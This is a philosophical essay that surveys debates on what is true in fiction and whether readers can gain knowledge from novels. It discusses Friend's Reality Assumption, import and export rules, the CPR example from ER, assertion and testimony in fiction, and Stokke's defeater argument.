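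Mikkonen (2011), in *There is no such thing as pure fiction*, recommends more caution about such worlds. He uses Jasper Fforde's Thursday Next novels to argue that readers sometimes need to avoid firm assumptions about what is possible or necessary in a story. This advice is sensible for spaceships, but readers still need ordinary assumptions about people to understand a character like Arthur Dent.

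One could amend the Reality Principle to allow exceptions wherever good interpretation requires them. Friend replies that so many things could then justify an exception that likeness to reality would hardly constrain readers. The change also would not help with Adams's novel, where the problem comes from the counterfactual itself.

Relying on a society's shared beliefs to fill in everything a story leaves out would be worse. Many societies have accepted slavery or blamed mental illness on demons. If readers automatically filled in those societies' stories with such beliefs, slavery would be morally just in many works whose authors never raised the subject. Friend thinks readers should consult a society's beliefs only when they cannot make sense of part of a story without them.

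### Friend's Reality Assumption

Friend doubts that any single rule could generate everything that is true in every story. But she argues that every such rule needs facts to work from, and that these come from the real world. Her Reality Assumption (2017) is that everything true in the real world is also true in the story unless the work excludes it.

The Reality Assumption differs from the Reality Principle in where the reader starts. Under the Reality Principle, a reader starts with the basic truths and works out what would follow from them, so one bizarre premise can upset everything else. A reader using the Reality Assumption starts with all the facts and removes those that conflict with the work. For *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, she removes some facts about space travel and how planets form, but keeps ordinary psychology because nothing in the novel conflicts with it.

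The Reality Assumption therefore supplies premises, not a rule of inference, and readers still have to decide what to infer from them. Facts about what real vipers can do belong to "The Speckled Band" unless the story excludes them, but readers have to interpret Holmes's explanation to decide whether it does. The assumption likewise leaves room for both readings of *The Turn of the Screw*. *Fictional truth*, which defends the Reality Principle, largely agrees with this account but insists on a general rule that someone could state.

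Critics have suggested that readers should import real-world facts into a story only once they know it is realistic. Friend answers with the Grimms' tale of the Frog Prince, in which a princess promises to love a talking frog if he fetches her golden ball from a well. The Grimms don't explain why she can't fetch it herself, or why she runs off afterwards. Readers understand both immediately because they know about wells, frogs and people.

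She also cites experiments on comprehension. Gernsbacher, Goldsmith and Robertson (1992) gave people a story in which Tom steals money from the shop where his friend Joe works, and later learns that Joe was fired because of the missing money. Participants then read a sentence about how long Tom's guilt, or another emotion such as pride, would last, and they read it faster when the emotion was guilt. Participants might have worked out his guilt only when they reached that sentence, so in another experiment the researchers left it out and had people pronounce a printed word as fast as they could. People were slower when the word named an emotion that didn't fit the story. Haenggi, Gernsbacher and Bolliger (1994) found the same pattern in skilled and less skilled readers, for places as well as emotions.

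These results are good evidence that readers apply their beliefs about people to a story without trying to, but not that those beliefs are all true. Someone with mistaken ideas about how thieves feel would presumably have drawn a mistaken conclusion just as quickly. The Reality Assumption, by contrast, concerns what is actually true.

Weisberg and Goodstein (2009) tested import more directly. Their participants read three short stories, ranging from realistic to very unrealistic, and judged whether facts that the stories did not mention were true in them. These facts included that 2 + 2 = 4, that people have hearts, that it is rude to pick one's nose and that Washington, D.C., is the capital of the United States. For the realistic story, participants accepted about three-quarters of the mathematical and scientific facts. For the other stories, they accepted mathematical facts at the same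 rate but only about half of the scientific ones. Even for the least realistic story, they accepted more than a quarter of the facts about social conventions.

Friend takes this as support for her view, since participants assumed that some real facts held in every story. But the facts had no bearing on the characters or the plot, so it is hard to see what in the stories ruled out half of the scientific facts. If readers rejected only the facts a story contradicts, they should have accepted more. The figures suggest only a weaker tendency to assume real facts, which declines as a story gets stranger. Friend could reply that her claim is about what is true in the stories, and that participants were sometimes wrong about that.

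An experiment by Graesser and colleagues (1998) fits her view better. They used chapters of Alan Lightman's novel *Einstein's Dreams*, which describe villages where time runs backwards, goes in a circle or stands still. Most readers could tell which conclusions followed when these relied on ordinary assumptions about time. When the conclusions relied on the strange kinds of time, only readers trained in literature did better than chance. This is what one would expect if readers start by assuming that a story's world works like the real one and find it hard to drop that assumption.

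All of this describes what readers do, and Friend thinks it is implausible that they are doing it wrongly. Children and people across cultures can follow stories, and authors leave things out because they expect readers to fill them in from the real world. A reader who refused to do so would often fail to understand why the author wrote what she did.

### Facts no reader could consider

If everything true in reality is also true in every story that does not exclude it, then it is true in *Candide*, which Voltaire published in 1759, that California had a major earthquake in 1906 and that Friend cannot do without her morning coffee. In any story that never mentions Emma Hamilton, Lord Nelson's mistress, she has exactly as many hairs on her head as she really had. Voltaire could not have known most of these facts, and no reader could consider all of them.

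Friend replies that readers don't have to imagine everything that is true in a story. For a claim to be true in a story, the work need only *invite* readers to imagine it, meaning that if the question came up and they had to choose between imagining the claim and imagining its opposite, they should choose the claim. A reader of *Things Fall Apart* who does not imagine Okonkwo killing the boy Ikemefuna has missed the plot, and one who does not notice his guilt has missed something important. Readers may never think about gravity in Umuofia or Gulliver's internal organs, but if someone asked, it would be absurd to deny that they were there.

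She says the same of the Higgs boson, the particle that physicists connect with mass. If it had no effect in the world of *Candide*, the book would be a kind of science fiction. Mentioning the particle would be strange in a summary of *Candide*, but it would be just as strange in a summary of Edward Gibbon's history of the Roman Empire, and nobody doubts that Gibbon's Romans obeyed the laws of physics.

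Some philosophers would count as true in a story only what the author, or an idealised version of the author, could have believed or intended. Friend objects that this might leave out facts that matter. In Friend's example, Voltaire uses the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 as evidence against the idea that this is the best of all possible worlds, and later, more damaging earthquakes are relevant to how good his argument is. This example is less convincing than the one about gravity, because Voltaire is arguing against a claim about the real world. A reader can use later earthquakes to judge that claim whether or not they are also true in *Candide*.

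The literary theorist Richard Walsh makes a similar complaint about minimal departure, as Ryan reports. He thinks readers should infer only what is worth inferring, because otherwise they will never finish building the story's world. For example, Flaubert does not mention Bordeaux in *Madame Bovary*, and perhaps no useful interpretation depends on the city existing in the novel's world. Ryan answers that her principle mainly rules out interpretations. It does not require readers to think about Bordeaux, but it does rule out any interpretation based on Bordeaux not being part of France. She adds that Walsh offers no test of which inferences are relevant.

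Friend accepts that people usually care only about the truths they would call part of the story. Someone interpreting Hamlet's state of mind may well need to ask about the symptoms of depression, but probably not about the stars in a nebula. She doubts that anyone could draw this line in advance for every work.

A more practical difficulty is that readers may not know the facts they need. The characters in Mantel's *Wolf Hall* refer to events that many readers have never heard of. If shared beliefs supplied the background, Friend says, a reader would have to poll her fellow citizens, most of whom know little Tudor history. Under the Reality Assumption, she should instead find out what actually happened. That would tell her what is true in the novel, but she would have learned the history from a source other than the novel.

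## When does truth in a story support a belief about the world?

A reader who looks up Tudor history to follow *Wolf Hall* is importing facts into the novel. Hazlett and Mag Uidhir argue that the assumption that lets her do this also lets her export facts from it. They set out the argument as two rules, one for import and one for export.

### The two rules

Both rules depend on a *similarity class*, the set of subjects on which a story is conventionally assumed to match reality. Strictly speaking, its members are propositions, and a proposition *p* belongs to the class *C* of a fiction *f* if and only if not-*p* does too. The class therefore specifies which questions have the same answer in the story as in reality, but not what the answers are.

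For *The Lord of the Rings*, these questions include whether people need water to survive, but not whether they have bank accounts. If Frodo took two hundred euros out of a cash machine, the audience would be astonished, but the scene would not be a mistake about real banking.

The two rules are roughly as follows:

- Import: if *p* belongs to *C* and *p* is true, then, other things being equal, *f* invites its audience to imagine *p*, so *p* is true in *f*.
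- Export: if *p* belongs to *C* and *p* is true in *f*, then, other things being equal, *f* invites its audience to believe *p*.

An invitation to believe depends only on whether the belief is warranted. Hazlett and Mag Uidhir compare it to a knowledgeable local telling a driver that there is a petrol station round the corner. The driver is warranted in assuming that it is open, even if the local did not mean to suggest so.

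"Other things being equal" covers different exceptions in the two rules. Import does not apply when the work states or implies otherwise, so Frodo can vanish when he puts on a ring even though real people do not. Export does not apply when someone in the audience has independent reason for doubt. In *Live Free or Die Hard*, a policeman whom the film presents as an ordinary man jumps onto a fighter jet in flight. Hardly anyone comes away believing that an ordinary man could do this, because nearly everyone already knows that he couldn't.

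The exceptions to import depend on the work, so they are the same for everybody, but the exceptions to export vary from person to person. For example, a bus driver watching a hospital drama may have warrant for a belief that a cardiologist watching the same episode should reject.

### Resuscitation in *ER*

In *ER*, CPR revives patients more often than not. Claims about medical procedures belong to the show's similarity class, so by Export the show invites viewers to believe that real CPR does too, although this is false on Hazlett and Mag Uidhir's figures.

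Because *p* belongs to the class, not-*p* does too, and not-*p* is true. By Import, *ER* therefore invites its audience to imagine that CPR does not usually work, although its scenes have made it true in the story that CPR usually does. Hazlett and Mag Uidhir call this conflict *import-export inconsistency* and argue that every unrealistic fiction has it.

One could object that the story is not inconsistent. Import does not apply when the work indicates otherwise, and *ER* indicates otherwise every time CPR revives another patient. On a strict reading, then, the real success rate is never part of the story, so the story contains no contradiction. This objection does not affect Hazlett and Mag Uidhir's other description of the problem, which is that the show violates expectations that its genre sets up. It also does not affect the false invitation to believe, which needs only Export.

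How false *p* is depends on which patients are counted. Hazlett and Mag Uidhir name no source or patient group for their figure of little more than 5 per cent, and current American figures are higher. The 2025 data from the Cardiac Arrest Registry to Enhance Survival (CARES) cover 140,427 people whom emergency crews tried to resuscitate after their hearts stopped outside hospital for reasons other than injury. Of these, 10.5 per cent left hospital alive. More than two-fifths died without reaching a hospital, so they would never have been patients in a drama like *ER*. Of those who reached one, 18.6 per cent survived to discharge. The American Heart Association (2025) gives survival rates of about 23.6 per cent for adults and 45.2 per cent for children whose hearts stop while they are already in hospital.

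All these figures are below half, so a viewer who concludes from *ER* that most such patients go home is wrong. But a patient who is revived may still die. In the CARES data, 44.8 per cent of the patients who reached a hospital lived long enough to be admitted, though some patients' hearts had restarted before they arrived. So a viewer who concludes only that about half of these patients survive the first emergency is not far wrong. Before she can export a belief from *ER*, she has to decide exactly what its scenes make true in the story.

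### Does similarity work in both directions?

Hazlett and Mag Uidhir derive Export from the fact that similarity is symmetric. If the world of *ER* is like the real world in medical matters, then the real world is like the world of *ER* in those matters. Someone who knew that the two agreed on every medical question could infer medical facts about either one from the other.

Viewers do not usually know this, however. Hazlett and Mag Uidhir start from a convention of *assuming* that the two worlds are similar, but when they explain why export gives warrant, they suppose that someone *knows* this. The difference hardly matters for import. If Tolkien never mentions Frodo's lungs, a convention that hobbits have ordinary lungs is enough to make it true in the story that Frodo has them. The difference does matter for export, because a convention cannot make CPR work in real hospitals. Writers and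 viewers may all assume that *ER* is accurate about medicine, but its accuracy depends on whether someone found out the facts and kept to them.

Importing and exporting claims also rely on different sources of information. When a reader imports a claim into a story, she uses what she already knows, and the immediate result of a mistake is a wrong idea of the story. When she exports a claim, she relies on a text that nobody need have checked, so an error in it gives her a false belief about the world. The story resembles the world exactly as much as the world resembles the story, but a reader who knows only the story has to trust its author.

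Hazlett asked for more than similarity in a 2013 post on the blog Aesthetics for Birds. He discusses a scene in the film *Brokeback Mountain* in which Ennis hears that his lover Jack has died in an accident with an exploding tyre, and immediately imagines a gang attacking Jack. Hazlett thinks that a viewer can learn from this scene that the threat of violence terrorised gay people in twentieth-century America. He is mainly interested in what Gendler calls *alief*, an automatic, emotional way of representing something, such as the fear people feel at a great height even when they know they are safe. But his conditions for knowledge would apply just as well to belief.

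One condition is that the film-makers would not easily have included the scene if the idea it expresses were false. This depends on the film's genre, the film-makers' sincerity and their reliability on the subject. The other condition is that the viewer would not easily have accepted the idea if it were false. For example, if the film had shown gay people living in fear of attacks by aliens, a sensible viewer would not have concluded that real gay people live in such fear.

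The symmetry of similarity does not guarantee either condition. *ER* seems to fail the first, since its writers included a misleading success rate. So even if the rate on screen had happened to be correct, a viewer who believed it might have had warrant under the 2011 rule but not knowledge.

### Exporting what one has just imported

Together, the two rules can give an audience warrant for believing facts that a story never mentions. Suppose a realistic hospital drama never mentions the normal level of potassium in the blood. The real level is a medical fact, so it is true in the drama by Import, and the audience then has warrant for believing it by Export. But a viewer who does not know the level cannot learn it from a programme that never mentions it. Export should therefore apply only to claims that are true in the story because of something in the text, rather than only through Import.

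A viewer who already knows the level gains nothing either, because she supplies the fact herself and the story adds no evidence for it. Similarly, Jones holds that a story teaches a reader nothing new if it only reminds her of something she already knew.

A reader can use a false belief to fill in the details of a story, and later take the story as support for that belief. Suppose she thinks that Vikings wore horned helmets, and she reads a novel in which the raiders put on helmets, with no mention of horns. She imagines horns, and a year later she remembers horned helmets in the novel. She now seems to have a second source for her belief, although she supplied the horns herself.

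Strictly, she has misapplied Import, which covers only true claims, but she cannot notice this while she still believes in the horns. Friend's *Fiction, Belief and Understanding* (2023) points out that what psychologists call readers' "prior knowledge" can include false assumptions. Hazlett and Mag Uidhir acknowledge in a note that authors and audiences can have false beliefs, but they set this aside.

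The same thing can happen across a whole society. Huemer, Molinari and Petrolini (2022), in *The Trade between Fiction and Reality*, take an example from the philosopher Adriana Clavel-Vazquez. People resist the idea that women can be as morally transgressive as men, so stories have far fewer deeply flawed heroines than heroes. This shortage then makes the bias harder to notice and overcome. Unlike the horns, this pattern is in the stories, but it is poor evidence about women because the writers may have taken it from a bias their audiences already had.

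A reader can learn only from what the text supplies, but this includes much that the text does not state. Friend's example is Min Jin Lee's novel *Pachinko*, in which Yoseb, a Korean in Osaka in 1933, gets polite smiles from Japanese strangers until they hear his accent. A reader can infer that some Koreans look no different from Japanese people and that Japanese people at the time held certain prejudices about Koreans, although Lee states neither outright.

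Import helps the reader draw these conclusions. The passage goes on to call Koreans cunning, and a reader has to know something about prejudice to see that this is the Japanese characters' opinion and not the narrator's. Friend makes the same point about non-fiction with a passage from a cricket memoir. Someone who doesn't know the game can learn only that England had an advantage and lost it, while someone who knows it can also tell that two of the England bowlers were superb.

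### Stories filled in from shared beliefs

Readers can export less from a story under the Mutual Belief Principle, which fills in the story from what the author's community believed. The similarity is still symmetric, but it now holds between the story and those beliefs. In Walton's tale of sailors in danger of falling off a flat earth, there is a precipice because the teller's society believed in one. A reader can infer that the society held this belief, but not that the earth is flat.

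To conclude anything about the world, the reader needs a reason to think the community was right. People generally know what their neighbours eat and wear, but a whole society can be wrong about what causes a disease. So an old story may be a good source on the customs of its first audience and a poor one on medicine.

García-Carpintero quotes Lewis's suggestion that an author and readers may share an understanding that what is true in the fiction will not depart, "on general questions if not on particulars", from what the author takes to be the truth. Even if the author keeps to this understanding, the reader learns only what the author believes, which may be wrong.

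### Knowing the class without knowing the facts

To use the Export rule, a reader has to know which subjects belong to the story's similarity class. If she could find this out only by comparing the story with the facts, she would need to know the facts already, and the rule would be useless to her. Jones thinks readers who rely on resemblance are usually in something like this position.

Jones adds that a partial comparison can mislead. A reader may find a playground bully in a novel so like the bullies she remembers that she also accepts the novel's explanation that he is deeply insecure. Jones says there is plenty of evidence against insecurity as an explanation for typical bullies.

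Hazlett and Mag Uidhir partly answer the circularity objection. Genre does much to determine the similarity class, and people can usually tell a work's genre from its cover, blurb or poster. A viewer can know that *ER* is supposed to match reality about medicine without knowing any medicine, so using genre to identify the class is not circular.

Genre is less helpful for deciding which details to believe. Hazlett and Mag Uidhir accept that the similarity class of an action film leaves out ordinary luck, because audiences expect the hero to be luckier than real people. One could argue that the class for hospital dramas similarly includes how doctors perform CPR but not how often it works, since the plot may need patients to survive. If so, *ER* does not invite a false belief about success rates. Hazlett and Mag Uidhir say the show does not depict its doctors as miraculously lucky, but a viewer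 who does not know the real rate cannot tell whether the doctors on screen are lucky.

A viewer may also change her mind about a film's similarity class while watching. The Japanese film *Vengeance Is Mine* (1979) seems to be a true-crime drama until its final scene, when a murderer's father and wife throw his remains from a mountain and the remains hang in mid-air. The viewer can either call the scene grossly unrealistic or decide that gravity was not in the film's similarity class after all, but she must already know how things fall to make that choice.

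Viewers may get no such warning of a historical error. In *The Tudors*, Cardinal Wolsey kills himself in prison, but the real Wolsey died of an illness on his way to answer charges of treason. A viewer who does not know how the real Wolsey died has no reason to revise the class when she sees the scene.

A viewer who knows no Tudor history can still use evidence about the makers of a series to judge how far to trust it. Hazlett and Mag Uidhir report that Michael Hirst, who created *The Tudors*, said it was meant to be an entertaining soap opera and not history. Knowing this would give her reason not to trust it very far. They suggest that if she treats the series as a period drama loosely inspired by history, it supports only a few broad beliefs about the real world, such as that Henry was king and married Anne Boleyn.

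Evidence of this kind is not circular, but she cannot use it to work out which details are wrong. Even people who compare the series with history can make mistakes. When Hazlett and Mag Uidhir list real facts that *The Tudors* changes, they say that Henry's sister Margaret married the king of France. In fact, his sister Mary did, and Margaret married the king of Scotland.

Friend offers a more cautious version of the rule. If a reader is justified in taking a work to be accurate on some subject, she is justified in believing what it implies about that subject, unless she has reason to distrust it. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* has a ghost, but a reader can learn from it that many people who escaped slavery ended up in Cincinnati. A reader who knows that Michael Crichton is unreliable about climate change should not believe what his novel *State of Fear* implies about climate scientists.

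Friend's version requires readers to have some justification for trusting the particular work on the particular subject. This is a stricter requirement, but it avoids treating a convention of assuming that a work is accurate as if it were knowledge that the work is accurate.

### Beliefs that readers do not notice acquiring

The Export rule is easiest to picture as advice to a reader who considers a claim, checks its subject and decides whether to believe it. Huemer, Molinari and Petrolini object that philosophers on both sides of the debate often treat readers as perfectly rational and in full control of what they take from a story. They compare import and export to trade between countries. When a reader works out the moral of a novel and decides to accept it, the goods pass through customs. But they say much more crosses by "smuggling", when readers pick up assumptions, biases, role models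 and habits without noticing.

Their evidence that readers take things from fiction without noticing is mixed. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, young readers copied the hero's blue jacket and yellow waistcoat, and the city of Leipzig banned the outfit. But people who dress as a character usually know where they got the idea. The philosopher Ema Sullivan-Bissett discusses two experiments that provide better evidence. In one, people who imagined a strong woman showed less implicit gender bias than people who imagined a holiday. In the other, using a virtual-reality headset to experience having dark skin reduced implicit racial bias. These results suggest that imagining something can change attitudes people may not know they have. But neither experiment used a novel or tested beliefs about facts, and neither shows that most of what readers take from fiction goes unnoticed.

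Friend, who is much more optimistic about learning facts from fiction, also thinks that readers mostly import and export without being aware of it, but that they do so selectively. Competent readers of *Pachinko* do not come to believe that Yoseb existed, though few of them consider the question. People similarly follow the grammar of their own language without thinking about it. So a reader can export a claim without noticing and still be influenced by the right things, such as the story's genre and subject.

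Suppose two viewers believe what *ER* shows about CPR. The first would not have believed it if she had seen it in a cartoon, but the second would have. On Hazlett and Mag Uidhir's account, the realism of *ER* makes warrant available to both. But the second viewer's belief does not depend on that realism, so it is hard to see how the realism could justify it.

The Export rule concerns what audiences have warrant to believe, not how they come to believe it, so the smuggling objection does not refute it as a standard for judging beliefs. The objection does make the rule less useful as advice, because people cannot apply a rule to a belief they do not notice forming.

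Huemer, Molinari and Petrolini reject censorship, which they think would block the good effects of fiction along with the bad. They want fiction writers to take responsibility for what they depict, and readers to stay critical and aware of how stories can affect them. They compare this awareness to Freudian analysis, in which uncovering a hidden motive is supposed to weaken it. But a viewer who knows that television influences people may still not know which of her own beliefs came from it.

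The rule may be more useful to her later, when she is about to rely on one of those beliefs. Suppose she has to discuss with her elderly father whether he would want doctors to attempt CPR, and she asks herself why she thinks it usually works. If she remembers getting the idea from *ER*, she can consider whether a hospital drama is good enough evidence and look up the real figures. If she has forgotten the source, she has no particular story to apply the rule to.

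## Does a statement in a novel count as someone's word?

The Export rule relies on a story resembling the world. But people usually learn a date or a name more simply, by being told. Philosophers call this *testimony*. In an abstract on PhilPeople, the philosopher Kathleen Stock describes it as, roughly, conveying information with the aim that the hearer believe it partly on the speaker's say-so. Gendler also had testimony in mind when she described clearinghouse learning.

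A. S. Byatt's novel *The Children's Book* contains the sentence "In 1884, the Fabian Society branched out of the Fellowship of the New Life." The Fabians were British socialists, and the sentence is true. Someone who read it in a history of socialism would have the historian's word for it. If readers of the novel have Byatt's word for it in the same sense, they can rely on her as they would on any well-informed person. Whether they have her word depends on what novelists are doing when they write such sentences, and on what testimony requires.

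### Invention, assertion or both

To assert something is, roughly, to put it forward as true, so that others can fault you if it is false. When George Eliot writes that a linen-weaver called Silas Marner worked in a stone cottage, she offers this for readers to imagine rather than asserting it, and nobody corrects her by pointing out that there was no such man. Philosophers call such statements *fictive*. They disagree about what authors are doing when they write true sentences like Byatt's.

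John Searle and Gregory Currie think a novel can be a patchwork of mostly fictive statements and occasional assertions by the author. García-Carpintero (2019), in *Assertions in Fictions*, quotes a sentence from Ian Fleming's *Thunderball* that describes New Providence, the island where Nassau stands, as a drab slab of land with some very beautiful beaches. On the patchwork view, Fleming briefly interrupts the story to tell readers about the Bahamas.

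However, readers also have to imagine Bond on that drab island, so the sentence seems to belong to the story as well. Stock allows for this because she holds that every statement in a work of fiction is fictive, but that the author also asserts some of them, and so asks readers to both imagine and believe them. In Karen Joy Fowler's novel *We Are All Completely Beside Ourselves*, the narrator mentions the release of two dolphins from the University of Hawaii in 1977, which led to charges of grand theft. On Stock's view, Fowler makes this part of the narrator's world and also informs her readers that it happened.

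James Mahon, Neri Marsili and Stokke deny that novelists assert anything within a novel. Philip Sidney had already written of the poet that "he nothing affirms, and therefore never lieth". *Fictions that don't tell the truth* (Marsili 2024) calls this arguably the most influential view among philosophers and narrative theorists, although Stokke describes the patchwork view as the mainstream one.

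In *Novel Assertions*, Dixon (2022) rejects Mahon's reasons. For Mahon, an assertion is an explicit statement that people may fault for being false. In a written work, it must also affirm that the people and events it describes existed before the text did. Dixon argues that some sentences in novels meet these conditions. In *Wolf Hall*, Mantel writes that Princess Mary was born in 1516, and that Cardinal Wolsey meant to merge some thirty small monasteries into larger ones and spend their income on two colleges. Both statements are explicit, and Mantel intends them to describe the real world as well as the novel's.

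Dixon cites the reception of Heather Morris's *The Tattooist of Auschwitz*, which draws on a survivor's memories, as evidence that readers expect accuracy. The research centre at the Auschwitz Memorial criticised the book for errors about gassing methods, the use of penicillin and the railway stations on the main character's journey.

This criticism shows that people expect the novel to be accurate. It does not quite show that Morris asserted the details, because people also criticize errors that nobody asserted. For example, the wheeled carriages in *The Tudors* are a mistake, but showing a carriage on screen is not making a statement. Mahon could say that Morris failed to meet an expectation of her genre. He would find it harder to say this about the sentence on Princess Mary's birth, which would plainly be an assertion if it appeared in a biography.

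Philosophers who deny that novelists assert things can still accept that novelists inform people. In *Fictions that Purport to Tell the Truth*, Marsili (2023) argues that authors can communicate indirectly that what they recount as fiction is also true. They can deceive people in the same way. Marsili mentions the belief that Walter Scott's historical novels helped spread false ideas about Scottish folklore and history. If Scott intended this, on Marsili's view he misled his readers but did not lie.

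### Asserting by way of a story

García-Carpintero thinks that novelists do make assertions, but indirectly. People often do this in conversation. If someone invites a friend to dinner and she answers, "I have to study," she is indirectly saying that she isn't coming. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, listeners understand such answers because they assume that the speaker is cooperating, and they look for a message that would make her answer relevant.

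On García-Carpintero's account, a reader of Fowler's novel can reason in a similar way:

1. Fowler invites her readers to imagine the events of the novel, and commits herself to their being worth imagining.
2. The novel has serious ambitions, and animal rights is one of its themes.
3. For the events to be worth imagining in a novel of this kind, the facts that frame its moral questions should be true.
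4. So Fowler also commits herself to the truth of the sentences about the dolphins.

Fowler asserts exactly what her words mean, but her assertion is still indirect because readers must consider what kind of novel it is to know that she is asserting it. The same words in a farce about talking dolphins might not commit their author to anything.

García-Carpintero concludes that even learning plain facts from fiction can support strong cognitivism, which requires the fiction itself to be crucial to the learning. Mitchell Green, who formulated the view, disagrees because he thinks the fictional setting is not crucial to how readers learn such facts. But if García-Carpintero is right about how readers recognise the assertion, we cannot explain what they learned without mentioning the fiction.

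Green also objects that nobody can assert something merely by implying it. Suppose the friend could easily have come to dinner and studied afterwards. Her answer would be misleading, but most people would not call it a lie. Green argues that if she had asserted that she couldn't come, she would have lied, so she didn't assert it. García-Carpintero replies that lying requires an *explicit* assertion of what one believes to be false. On his view, the friend did assert that she couldn't come, but only indirectly, so she misled without lying.

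García-Carpintero's survey also reports two objections from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker. She argues that an indirect message is too ambiguous for the speaker to commit herself to it fully, and that the hearers are responsible for it because they choose to draw the inference. Ambiguity is less of a problem for Fowler, because her sentences about the dolphins are clear. But a reader may still doubt whether she vouches for them, and a novelist who has made a mistake can always answer that the book is a novel, which is more or less what Kennedy told Jones about his novels of Albany. Other philosophers avoid the difficulty by arguing that readers can rely on an author even when she is not telling them anything.

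### How much testimony requires

Most philosophers think that testimony is a kind of assertion, so that a person testifies to something only if she asserts it. Jennifer Lackey defends a broader view, on which testimony covers the conveying of information more generally. On her definition, a person testifies that *p* by an act of communication if and only if, at least partly because of the content of that act, one of two conditions holds:

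- she reasonably intends to convey the information that *p*; or
- other people can reasonably take the act as conveying the information that *p*.

Because the definition refers to content, it does not cover everything that people learn from hearing someone speak. In an example of Stokke's, a woman answers a sales call and recognises the caller's Australian accent. She learns that the caller is Australian, but the caller has not testified to it, because the content of the call has nothing to do with the caller's nationality. The definition does cover hints. If someone asks a colleague what she thinks of a new book and she answers, "I like the cover," then on Lackey's view she has testified that she did not like the book.

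Stokke combines the two views of testimony with the three views of what novels contain. The table shows, for each combination, whether a novel can include testimony.

| | Testimony requires assertion | Testimony is any conveying of information |
|---|---|---|
| Novels are a patchwork of assertion and invention | Yes | Yes |
| Some sentences are fictive and assertions at once | Yes | Yes |
| Novels contain no assertions | No | Yes |

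Only one of the six combinations rules out testimony. García-Carpintero's account belongs in the middle row if an indirect assertion is enough for testimony.

Stokke says that on Lackey's definition all works of fiction include testimony, because many or all of their declarative sentences convey something. But Eliot's sentence about Silas Marner conveys something only about the story, and nobody could reasonably take it to be about a real weaver. A reader who wants facts still has to find the sentences that convey information about the real world. And even if Byatt did testify that the Fabians branched out in 1884, that doesn't settle whether a reader is justified in believing her.

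### Fiction as a defeater

Stokke argues that the reader is not justified if she has only the novel to go on, whichever of the six combinations is correct. His argument depends on the idea of a *defeater*, something that removes or weakens a person's justification for a belief.

Suppose someone learned at school that Julius Caesar was assassinated in 44 BCE. She then reads in the *New York Times* that new evidence puts the assassination in 43 BCE. The article is a *rebutting* defeater, because it gives her a reason to think her belief is false. If she hears instead that her history teacher was incompetent, she has an *undercutting* defeater. It weakens her grounds for believing the date she learned, without being evidence for any other date. She can regain her justification if something defeats the defeater, for example if the report about the teacher turns out to be mistaken.

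Reductionists, who follow David Hume, say that people need positive evidence before they believe what others tell them. Anti-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, disagree. But nearly everyone on both sides accepts that a person does not know something if she has an undefeated defeater for it, meaning a reason to doubt it that nothing else counters.

Byatt's sentence is a good test because it is about as reliable as a novelist could make it. It is *non-accidentally true*, a notion that Stokke takes from Currie and Stock. Byatt followed the historical evidence, so she would have written "1885" if the Fabians had branched out that year. She would still have written "1884" if an unrelated fact, such as Queen Victoria's height, had been slightly different.

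Stokke thinks a reader who finds the sentence in the novel, and has no other evidence for it, is clearly not justified in believing it. He says the same about someone who reads on the opening page of *Wolf Hall* that Thomas Cromwell's father was called Walter. This reader knows that the novel is about Cromwell, but has only the vaguest idea who he was and no reason to think the book realistic. For all she knows, it could be like Seth Grahame-Smith's *Abraham Lincoln, Vampire Hunter*. Some novels even give historical figures different parents from their real ones.

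The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows something on the basis of a statement while she has an undefeated defeater for believing it.
2. Authors make up many, perhaps most, of the statements in works of fiction, and a made-up statement is true only by accident if it is true at all.
3. So the fact that a statement occurs in a work of fiction is an undercutting defeater for believing it on the basis of that statement.
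4. A reader who has only the novel to go on has nothing to defeat this defeater.
5. So she does not know what the statement communicates, even if it is non-accidentally true.

The second step rests on the same point as the story of Sue, whose invented accusation against her boss happened to be true. But Bob was justified in believing an unreliable statement, and Byatt's reader is in the opposite position. The sentence she relies on is reliable, but she isn't justified in believing it, because it appears among many that Byatt made up and nothing else she knows helps her tell them apart.

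Stokke applies the argument to every statement in a work of fiction, whether or not it is an assertion. So a supporter of the patchwork view can't answer the argument by saying that Byatt asserts the date, because her statement is still part of a novel.

Stokke does not apply the defeater to lessons that no statement in the work communicates, so he takes no position on whether a reader can learn from *A Christmas Carol* that greed leads to unhappiness. In an undergraduate thesis replying to Stokke, Levy (2025) argues that the defeater undermines factual claims but not moral truths. They disagree only about morals that an author states. In *Middlemarch*, for example, Eliot writes that a mind is narrow if it can't consider a subject from more than one side. A reader can compare this remark with the people she knows, so she doesn't have to rely on the novel alone. She can't check the founding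 date of the Fabian Society this way.

Stokke concludes that learning from fiction is fundamentally different from learning from testimony, because the fact that someone told you something is not in itself a reason to doubt it. Even reductionists, who think testimony provides no evidence by itself, don't think it counts against believing what was said.

But ordinary testimony can also come with defeaters. In the party game in which each guest tells two truths and a lie, one guest says that she used to live in Peru. She says it because it is true, but nobody should believe it without some further clue. Her statement is in much the same position as Byatt's, so it may be more accurate to compare a novel with this kind of conversation than to contrast it with testimony in general. Stokke could accept the comparison, since he allows that novels may include testimony. The difference he identifies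 is that a novel always comes with a defeater, while only some conversations do.

### What restores justification

Stokke thinks that readers very often gain knowledge from novels, because they have evidence that defeats the defeater. A reader might know that *The Children's Book* is a historical novel, that the Fabian Society really existed, and that socialist organisations were springing up in the late nineteenth century. Stokke finds it plausible that this sort of knowledge is enough, though he says that how much a reader needs will depend on the case.

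None of these facts supports 1884 over 1885. They can justify believing the date only by giving the reader reason to think that Byatt was following the historical record, so that the reader can then take the date from the novel. A reader who had separate evidence for 1884 would not need the novel. So the most helpful evidence is that the author did not make the statement up, although Stokke says that the most common remedy is simply more evidence for the belief.

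He leaves open whether the defeater is the fact that the work is fiction or the reader's belief that it is. The difference might matter in an example from García-Carpintero, in which an author living under a dictatorship publishes a tedious "novel" full of reliable information and calls it fiction only to get it past the censors. If the defeater is the fact that a work is fiction, there arguably isn't one here, because the author was only pretending to write a novel. But if the defeater is the reader's belief, any reader fooled by the pretence has one.

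A referee for Stokke's paper objected that his argument proves too much. If invented statements undercut a true one in the same source, then apparently nobody should believe the BBC News or a Penguin science book without further evidence, since the BBC also broadcasts a lot of drama and Penguin also publishes many novels.

Stokke replies that the source is the particular work, not the broadcaster or publisher. Someone who learns about black holes from Stephen Hawking's *Black Holes and Baby Universes* is relying on that book, and it doesn't matter that Penguin also published Iris Murdoch's novel *The Black Prince*. Broadcasters use title sequences, music and newsreaders at desks to mark where the news begins and ends. Invented statements are rare within the news, so the defeater doesn't apply there. Where they are common, as in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, Stokke thinks it may apply.

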